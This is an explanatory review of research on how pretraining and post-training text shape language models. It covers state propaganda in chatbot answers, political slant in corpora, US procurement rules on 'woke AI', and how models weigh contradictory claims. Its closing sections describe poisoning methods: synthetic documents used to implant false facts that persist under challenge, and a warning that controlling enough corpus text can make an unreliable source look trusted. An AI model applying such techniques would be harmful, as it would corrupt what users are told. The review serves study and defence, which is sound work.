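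Other reports are less encouraging. In July, Euronews reported that researchers had found chatbots citing Russian propaganda from outlets under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). In October, the Global Disinformation Index published a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). Of the 128 answers it examined from each model, 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

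### Why the results differ

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between Greene and Shapiro's rate of under 10% and GDI's of about 70%. GDI deliberately looked for subjects on which Kremlin-aligned sites faced little competition, and it counted contested claims as well as false ones. Suppose that 2% of the questions people ask about the war concern such subjects and that a chatbot repeats a Kremlin claim in 70% of its answers to them. If it does so in 5% of its other answers, its overall rate is

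$$0.02 \times 0.70 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.063$$

or 6.3%. An average over thousands of questions can therefore be low even when a chatbot is unreliable on little-reported events. Someone asking about an obscure village or a newly invented scandal would learn little from that average.

Waight and colleagues measured which of two answers was more favourable to a government. Suppose a chatbot describes the legal powers of China's parliament in both Chinese and English, but adds only in English that the parliament almost never opposes the party leadership. The Chinese answer is more favourable, but it may contain no false statement, so a test that counts false claims would not detect the difference. The comparison also has limits, because the more favourable answer can still be highly critical.

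The language of a question may affect a model's tone more than its citations. According to the online journal Ridl, an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that the language of a question had little effect on whether chatbots linked to pro-Kremlin sources. The subject had much more effect, and questions about NATO or peace talks produced such links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. Waight and colleagues found large differences between languages, but the two findings are compatible, because links depend largely on what a search engine finds, while tone may come from pretraining text. Good results in English do not guarantee good results in other languages. In a separate test of questions about voting in the 2026 US election, Greene and Shapiro found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

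Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a link to a Russian site shows what the search tool found that day, and the page may never have been in the model's corpus. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that chatbots often send users to state media because it is free to read, while much of the Western press is behind paywalls. This difference in access affects both pretraining and search, but a model can encounter state media through only one of them.

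Li, Haider and colleagues showed that retrieved text can strongly affect answers. They gave four models state media articles to read, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments mostly write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Giving the models articles from all the countries in a dispute made their answers more consistent across languages, but often made them agree less with Wikipedia on who controls each territory. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer ones might handle such sources better.

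A developer can quickly respond to a bad search result by blocking the site, and GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that belong to hostile states. Such a list would do much less to reduce a slant learned in pretraining, since most of the official wording in CulturaX was on other kinds of site. A model already trained on that wording would also keep what it learned.

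## Does political slant in the corpus reach a model's answers?

Most studies find that assistants lean left on social and cultural questions, a finding that *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) calls the emerging consensus. A corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning text could produce this lean, because a model learns to match the proportions of its training text. State media can hardly explain how models answer questions about taxes, abortion or immigration, since it supplied only about 0.2% of the English web pages in FineWeb in 2025.

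### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political slant in the training text of three models whose corpora do not overlap. The revised version of their study covers Olmo 3; Pythia, which was trained on an older corpus called the Pile; and Falcon 2, which a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers left out code and mathematics, drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main mix and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and then dropped documents that weren't in English.

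Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider a document's wording, its positions and what it left out. "Death tax", for example, counted as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning. If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label was kept, and if one chose left and the other right, Gemma's was kept.

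| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main mix | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, sample answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 94% or more of the documents in every dataset were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics.

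The researchers tested the two models on 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled. The models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If they missed documents at the same rates in Olmo 3's main mix, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77. The models also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. That rate must be far lower in a corpus full of recipes and medical papers, but neutral documents are so common that even a 1% rate would account for about a sixth of the documents labelled left or right in the main mix.

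Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from. In Olmo 3's main mix, 84.6% of the documents from a list of popular American news sites came from left-leaning outlets. But the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the figure would have been 79% if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

The labels are also based on American politics. The instructions equated left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones, but Indian party politics was among the most common subjects of the political documents in RefinedWeb and the Pile. An article praising an Indian nationalist party for expanding welfare has no obvious place on that scale.

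### The correlation between corpus and model

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, including environmental protection, migration, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. A corpus's stance on a policy is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents in support and $O$ the number opposed. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. On free markets and deregulation the numbers were 397 and 1,153, for a stance of −0.49.

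The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model 2,160 times, in varied wording, and scored how consistently it agreed or disagreed.

Across the eight issues, models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stances in their training text. The correlation was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main mix, and 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

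A correlation over eight points is imprecise, and Falcon 2's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven comparisons in the average also involve versions of Olmo 3. The labels add uncertainty too, since two people who judged 200 documents agreed well on environmental protection (0.89, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on budget cuts (0.48).

A more serious difficulty is that the corpora resemble each other. RefinedWeb's stances have a correlation of 0.956 with those of Olmo 3's main mix. Together with Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, this means that Falcon 2's correlation with Olmo 3's main mix, on which it did not train, must be at least

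$$0.88 \times 0.956 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.88^2)(1 - 0.956^2)} \approx 0.70$$

A high correlation therefore can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus. It also doesn't measure how strong the model's stances are, because a model whose stances were all half as strong as those in its corpus would still have a correlation of 1. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish a cause.

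### Why different corpora lean the same way

All the datasets leaned the same way on all eight issues, and the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. This suggests that the slant did not come from individual curators' politics, since teams in Abu Dhabi and Seattle used different methods and still produced corpora with similar slants.

Heavier selection doesn't seem to have created the leftward slant. The Olmo team selected its text more heavily than RefinedWeb's makers did, but Olmo 3's main mix has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text. A simpler explanation is that every team collects text from the same English-language web, where left-leaning writing is more common or easier to crawl. Quality filters can still favour some social groups over others without changing the political balance much.

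Curation affected the strength of the slant. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from Olmo 3's two pretraining datasets on foreign and economic policy. The ratio also varied within one laboratory, as the two pretraining datasets for the earlier Olmo 2 had ratios of about 2.8 and 3.1. Curators may share assumptions that push all their corpora the same way, which a comparison with the raw crawl could reveal. These teams were selecting for test scores, but a curator who set out to remove one side's newspapers could surely produce a different corpus.

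### Training on partisan text

Experiments that change the training text give better evidence of cause. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan corpora and gave them a political quiz before and after. The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. In the largest shift they highlight, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale that runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10. Most shifts were much smaller, and the researchers suspected that the corpora were too small, or the extra training too short, to undo what the models had already learned.

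In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023), researchers trained Llama 2 on partisan tweets and had it write 100 responses on each of several controversies. Its responses showed clear partisan divides on subjects such as abortion. Ceron and colleagues cite later work in which further training made models slightly less left-leaning. They also cite a 2026 study in which changing a model's leaning in one language changed its answers in others. In an experiment with scripted Chinese news, Waight and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a 13-billion-parameter model.

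In all of these experiments, the researchers added the new text after the rest of the training text, which probably exaggerates its effect. A direct test would be to pretrain two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in political balance. Ceron and colleagues leave the effect of changing the training data to future work.

### What post-training adds

The two studies that compare base models with post-trained ones reach different conclusions about the stage of training at which political slant begins. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, though less strongly. Only six of the base model's eight stances were statistically significant.

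In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked base and post-trained versions of three models policy questions from two large surveys of American voters. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 were near the centre, while the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was already on the Democratic side, at −1.73. Post-training moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0, which put all three at about −2.75. The researchers concluded that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean, and that pretraining text is not the main cause.

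A base model that answers partly at random will also score near the centre, whatever it has learned. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first answer. The other three usually gave the same answer in either order, so randomness can't fully explain their nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions. Ceron and colleagues asked each question many more times, which makes a faint lean easier to detect. Both sets of results would make sense if pretraining produces a weak, inconsistent lean and post-training makes it strong and consistent.

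Olmo 3's post-training data could well carry a political slant into the model's answers. Only 2.6% of its sample answers are political, but left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one. The most common subjects of the left-leaning answers include stereotypes, discrimination and respectful treatment of different groups, and some of this text seems to come from an assistant declining harmful requests. A developer who only wants a model to refuse to insult minorities may therefore also be adding text that a classifier, and perhaps the model, treats as left-leaning.

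Post-training can also make a model's writing more balanced. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that steered a model's internal activity towards different political positions as it wrote. When steered towards progressive advocacy, the base model wrote it, but the post-trained version still wrote balanced text. A partisan score computed from the internal activity moved by the same amount in both versions. Post-training had changed what the model wrote without removing the political associations it had learned earlier.

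The form of the question may strongly affect a model's answer. Aldahoul and colleagues required a one-word answer, such as "support" or "oppose", which leaves no room for balance. Several models refused to take a position when told to answer as a language model instead of as a voter. In a separate experiment with voters, the researchers detected no persuasive effect from ordinary conversations with models about policy. Models told to argue for one side changed people's attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions.

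### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

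That December, the White House's budget office (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo leaves out the order's reference to DEI. It requires agencies to obtain a vendor's usage policy, technical summaries and user guides, along with a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can also ask for the results of any bias tests and for details of what a developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects accuracy. The memo doesn't require vendors to describe the political make-up of their training text. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

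The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, came closer to regulating the corpus itself. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance and listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including the selection of training data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). A contractors' association objected that companies reselling or running someone else's model cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

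GSA then largely backed down in the version that took effect on 19 October, which drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the order's original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling one model to both may therefore face two versions of the rule.

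### What developers say they changed

Political pressure has also come from outside procurement. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that scores how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports the results.

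| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic describes two ways of making Claude even-handed, both applied after pretraining. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a user's question. The other, in use since early 2024, is training that rewards answers that fit chosen character traits. Anthropic's 2026 election update describes the same approach. Musk planned instead to rewrite the corpus used to train Grok.

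OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn’t have political bias in any direction". It tested its models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, each written in liberal, neutral and conservative versions. The topics came from American party platforms and cultural debates, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, which reports a 30% reduction in bias. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 remained mostly neutral but still gave some one-sided answers to emotionally charged prompts, more so to strongly liberal prompts than to conservative ones.

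These are developers' own tests, and a model can do well on them while choosing liberal answers in a survey. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with voters in the 2022 survey, and every model fell on the Democratic side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most conservative models but only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

### Balanced, representative and accurate answers

A balanced model gives each side's case equal care, a representative model reflects what people believe, and an accurate model follows the evidence. Suppose 60% of voters believe crime rose in a year when it fell. A balanced model would support both claims equally, a representative model would answer "it rose" 60% of the time, and an accurate model would always answer "it fell."

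A model can be balanced between the parties without being representative of voters, even where no facts are in dispute. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, Aldahoul and colleagues put the median American voter at about 0.30. A model at 0.5, halfway between the parties, would be well to the right of that voter. The result also depends on the comparison group, since the models in the study looked moderate beside members of Congress on the main partisan scale. A developer who wants a representative model has to decide whom it should represent, which is harder for a product sold in many countries.

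The executive order calls for both truth and neutrality, but training for one may work against the other. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made the larger ones lean further left. Either the evidence favoured the left on the questions they tested, or the text they used to teach truthfulness was itself slanted. A political-lean score can't distinguish between these explanations, so the disputed claims would have to be checked.

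A curator who tries to balance a corpus faces the same problem. To match the documents in RefinedWeb that favour stronger environmental protection, the curator would have to repeat those opposing it almost four times. The repeated documents might include both legitimate opinions, such as that a regulation costs too much, and errors, such as that the planet isn't warming. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal numbers, partly because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism. They would prefer that developers document the political make-up of their training text, so that outsiders can trace a model's stances back to it.

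## Can a model tell truth from error in contradictory text?

Any corpus drawn from the web contains contradictory accounts of the same events, and a developer who leaves them all in relies on the model to tell which are true. A model that repeats accounts in proportion to how often they appear will usually be right where most of the text is right, but not where the false account is as common as the true one. Large models can learn to recognise junk such as shuffled pages, but a false report of a battle can read exactly like a true one. A model could still favour the true account if something in its training favoured true statements over equally common false ones.

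### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models can tell truth from error by training them from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with every solution written out step by step. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format and style, so these features did not show which solutions were correct.

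In one corpus, the errors were random, so each wrong solution contained its own slip. One might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other corpus, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, like a false story that everyone tells in the same way. For example, if the rule was to multiply out a(b + c) as ab + c, every wrong solution simplified 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 5.

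### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

Researchers usually test whether a model favors right answers by checking whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are right, and the wrong ones take four equally common forms. A model that only copies these frequencies, and can't predict which error goes with which problem, gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. It therefore passes every comparison, even though it gives the wrong answers a combined probability of 0.5.

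Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer, and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

In the example this gives 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, which correctly shows no preference. Counting only one of the four wrong answers would give 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. In the main experiment each problem had about 12 possible wrong answers, so the usual test would have exaggerated the preference even more.

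### Random and coherent errors

The right answer's share of the probability depended on the kind of error and on the size of the model.

| Parameters | Against random errors | Against a coherent error | Against a coherent error, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

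At 86 million parameters, the model favoured the truth over random errors by 9 percentage points more than frequency alone would explain. The usual test, which compares the right answer with the error that the corpus contained, overstated this advantage about fourfold, with the right answer winning in 87.4% of pairs. On a second corpus with a different generator, the advantage over random errors was almost the same, with the truth favoured in 59.4% of pairs.

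The low shares for the smaller models don't show a preference for falsehood, because small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training text. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a similar corpus with no errors, it still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers. A model with 86 million parameters gave them only 0.3%.

The truth had no advantage over the coherent error at any model size. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false rules produced shorter answers, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter strings. Among answers of equal length, the largest model in the table was almost exactly neutral.

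A test on ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made false versions in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and false text assigned a higher probability to the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

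A likely explanation is that a model can learn one rule for all the right answers but has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as easy to learn as the true one, and the training objective rewards a model for predicting both. The difference also showed in the answers the models wrote. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained with a coherent error solved 35.5%.

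Random errors do less damage than you would expect from their number. In another experiment, the training text contained four random wrong solutions for every right one. A model that copied these frequencies would have given the right answer a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

### Errors with a learnable pattern

Errors can also follow a pattern without following a single rule. Krestnikov tested this on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, by changing how the wrong answer to each problem in the corpus was chosen. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined how far off the answer was, according to a fixed table of ten amounts. A model can learn such a table. In another version, the error came from a formula that was too hard for any of the models to learn.

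| How the corpus chose its errors | Right answer's share, 474 million parameters | Right answer's share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models could not learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The unlearnable formula was perfectly systematic, yet the models treated its errors like random ones. The result depended on whether a model could predict the error from the problem. This suggests that systematic errors gain an advantage only when their pattern is simple enough for the model to learn.

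The shares of about 43% may mean only that the pattern made the models less certain, not that they had come to prefer the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Together, the two figures imply that the model gave roughly 43% of the probability to the right answer, a little under a quarter to the pattern's wrong answer and a third to other wrong answers. Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

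### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper made stronger claims. It argued that models prefer truth because the system behind true answers has a shorter description, so the preference should grow as the false system gets more complicated. The main evidence was an experiment that varied the number of false rules behind the errors in the corpus. Models preferred the right answer in 47% of pairs with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten.

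The effect disappeared under the new measure. The right answer's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Adding rules had only split the errors among more wrong answers, as in the example with four wrong answers. A further experiment that made a single false rule more complicated also failed to show that complexity gives the right answer an advantage. Krestnikov therefore withdrew that claim, along with the claims that models favour coherent errors over the truth and that they prefer truth to random errors at every size. The title still mentions compression, but only as a possible interpretation.

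The models did favor the right answer over one coherent false rule, which added the same amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Against this rule, the right answer had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so the experiments don't rule out that models sometimes filter out a consistent error.

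These experiments also provide little direct evidence about commercial systems. The largest models had about 3 billion parameters, and nearly all of the text was computer-generated mathematics. A bigger model trained on varied text has many more clues to which of two accounts is true, but most of the clues researchers have tested are only indirectly related to truth.

### How often a claim appears

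When the false answers follow one rule, a model tends to prefer whichever answer is more common in its training text. Krestnikov varied the proportions of true and false answers for the smallest model and counted how often it preferred the false ones.

| False share of the text | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

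A model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair once false answers made up more than half of the text, so these results need not reflect an exaggerated trust in the majority. The small model had learned the proportions imperfectly.

How often a fact appears in the training text also strongly predicts whether a larger model recalls it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Olmo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mentioned both parts of it, such as "France" and "Paris". After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled the fact.

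All of these facts were true, and the count included any document that mentioned both names, even if it denied a connection between them. The study therefore shows that models recall common facts better than rare ones, not that they learn common falsehoods. But a model has as many chances to memorise a falsehood that appears in thousands of documents as an equally common fact.

### Formal style

Style also affects which claims a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* with biographies of 1,000 invented people, each with two conflicting sets of facts. One set might appear in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel, with five versions of each. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the biographies and checked which birth dates, universities and employers the model then assigned higher probability.

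| Conflicting texts | Cases in which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and in the Pythia family of models the preference grew with model size.

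Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models pick up this preference because formal texts more often agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added plain biographies that supported one version or the other. When the plain texts supported the newspaper and the novel equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine in ten supported the novel, the model began to favour novels, even for people it had seen no supporting texts about.

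The preference for formal writing is therefore flexible, and it could be useful in a corpus where careful writers are usually right. But the experiment further trained an already pretrained model on texts about invented people, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown. A 60% preference is also weak, and a moderate difference in how often the competing claims appear might outweigh it.

### The record of a source

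A model can learn to favour a particular source in much the same way. For one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two news sources. After training GPT-3 on this text, the researchers asked it about the other 20 chatbots.

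| Unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 had learned which source to follow and applied this to chatbots about which it had no other evidence. When a source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 followed it 92% of the time, far more often than if it were matching proportions.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a source's record can affect how much a model learns from new text. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a person. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Only one source's statements agreed with the other training text about the alias.

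In a later round of training, both sources introduced new aliases with nothing to confirm or contradict them. The model learned more from the previously reliable source. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. On one test, a new source did better than the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

This would help a model trained on both an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum. It also fits the earlier finding that a marker on useful text can protect a model from junk biographies. But in both experiments, "reliable" meant that a source agreed with the rest of the training text. Someone who controlled enough of that text could make an unreliable source look reliable.

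### Repetition in the prompt

Documents in a model's prompt, such as search results, can also contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation. A government registry might give one birth date and a social media user another. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

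All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Eleven of them favoured both governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model favoured the repeated information over the government's. The repetition moved the probability by an average of 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no evidence.

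Repeating the text affected the models far more than the number of people behind it. When two social media users each had their own copy of the table, the average change was 34 points. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, the change was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original preference.

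Treating copies as separate evidence can completely reverse a judgement. Suppose that every news outlet is right 70% of the time about yes-or-no questions. Three outlets independently report that an army destroyed a bridge. One outlet denies it, and nine others copy the denial. A reader who starts with no opinion and recognises the copies has one report against three, which gives odds of

$$(0.7/0.3)^{3-1} \approx 5.4$$

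to 1 that the army destroyed the bridge. A reader who counts all ten denials separately gets odds of

$$(0.7/0.3)^{10-3} \approx 377$$

to 1 that it did not.

Schuster and colleagues studied prompts, not pretraining, and had older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, choose an answer without reasoning first. Their results don't show that repetition overrides a source's credibility in the same way during pretraining, although a training objective that gives more weight to frequent text makes this plausible. More recent models still have trouble with contradictory documents. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples, including outdated information and misinformation, and found shortcomings in all of them.

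### What is true and what sounds true

A claim's plausibility is another clue, but it fails for surprising truths and popular misconceptions. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave Olmo 3 models a few correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked the models to label less obvious claims, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true will get such claims wrong.

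The researchers repeated the test on versions of the models saved at different points in pretraining. As training progressed, the models switched back and forth between labelling what was true and what sounded true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Such switches can be abrupt. On an arithmetic test in the same study, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to zero and then recovered within 40 billion tokens of training.

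The models may have encoded the facts throughout. Every true claim in the labelled examples also sounded true, so a model could reasonably have labelled the later claims by either truth or plausibility. The result suggests that pretraining produces both ways of judging a claim but doesn't determine which one a model will use. Wen and colleagues suspect that this depends partly on the text a model has recently trained on. Larger models switched less on easy tasks.

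### Why these clues can favour propaganda

Organised propaganda can look true by all of these clues. A government can have hundreds of newspapers print the same article, which makes its account common. Every copy gives the same figures, so the error is coherent. Professional journalists write the article in formal prose with few spelling mistakes, and it names a ministry as its source. Official Chinese wording also appears on many sites with no obvious connection to the government. Removing duplicates still leaves reworded versions of the article.

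If a state newspaper accurately reports football results, earthquakes and train timetables, most of what it prints will agree with the rest of the corpus. A model might then learn to favour that newspaper, and favour its reports about a war too. None of these experiments tested this with real state media, but it follows from the way GPT-3 applied a source's record to new subjects.

True accounts of a war can look less reliable than false ones because survivors may write informally, misspell names and disagree about dates and numbers. If ten witnesses give ten different estimates of the dead and a ministry gives one false figure ten times, the ministry's figure is the most common. A model may still learn from the witnesses that many people died, because they all agree on that.

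Propaganda that contradicts itself loses much of this advantage. Suppose the true account of who shot down an aircraft appears in 40% of documents, and four incompatible false accounts each appear in 15%. The false accounts are more common in total, but a model that copies these frequencies would still give the true account more often than any other. Such propaganda could still succeed if its aim was to make the model uncertain.

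### Whether a false story fits everything else

Defenders of training on contradictory text can reply that a false story may conflict with the rest of a model's training text. If a government falsely denies bombing a hospital, its denial may contradict ambulance records, aid agencies' reports, satellite photographs and death notices. A large model learns from all of these, so the true account may be easier to reconcile with the rest of its training text, even if the denial is more common.

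Krestnikov found some support for this in mathematics. In one experiment, the coherent false solutions also included checks against other kinds of problem. The right answer then won 70.9% of pairs in the smallest model and 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov used only the pairwise test for this experiment, which can exaggerate a preference, and warns against drawing conclusions from the difference between the two model sizes.

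Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Believe It or Not*, which studied how deeply a model can absorb a false fact that conflicts with what it has already learned. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

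Afterwards, the model usually applied the false facts even when it wasn't asked about them directly. After training on documents claiming that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it used the wrong temperature in recipes and in code for an oven. It usually kept to the false facts when another model argued against them over four turns. Extra reasoning didn't help much either. The reasoning of a different model, Qwen3 32B, included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but the model still chose 450°F.

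The results depended on how badly a false fact conflicted with basic knowledge. One false claim was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used this law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Plausible claims about recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, were much more durable than this one.

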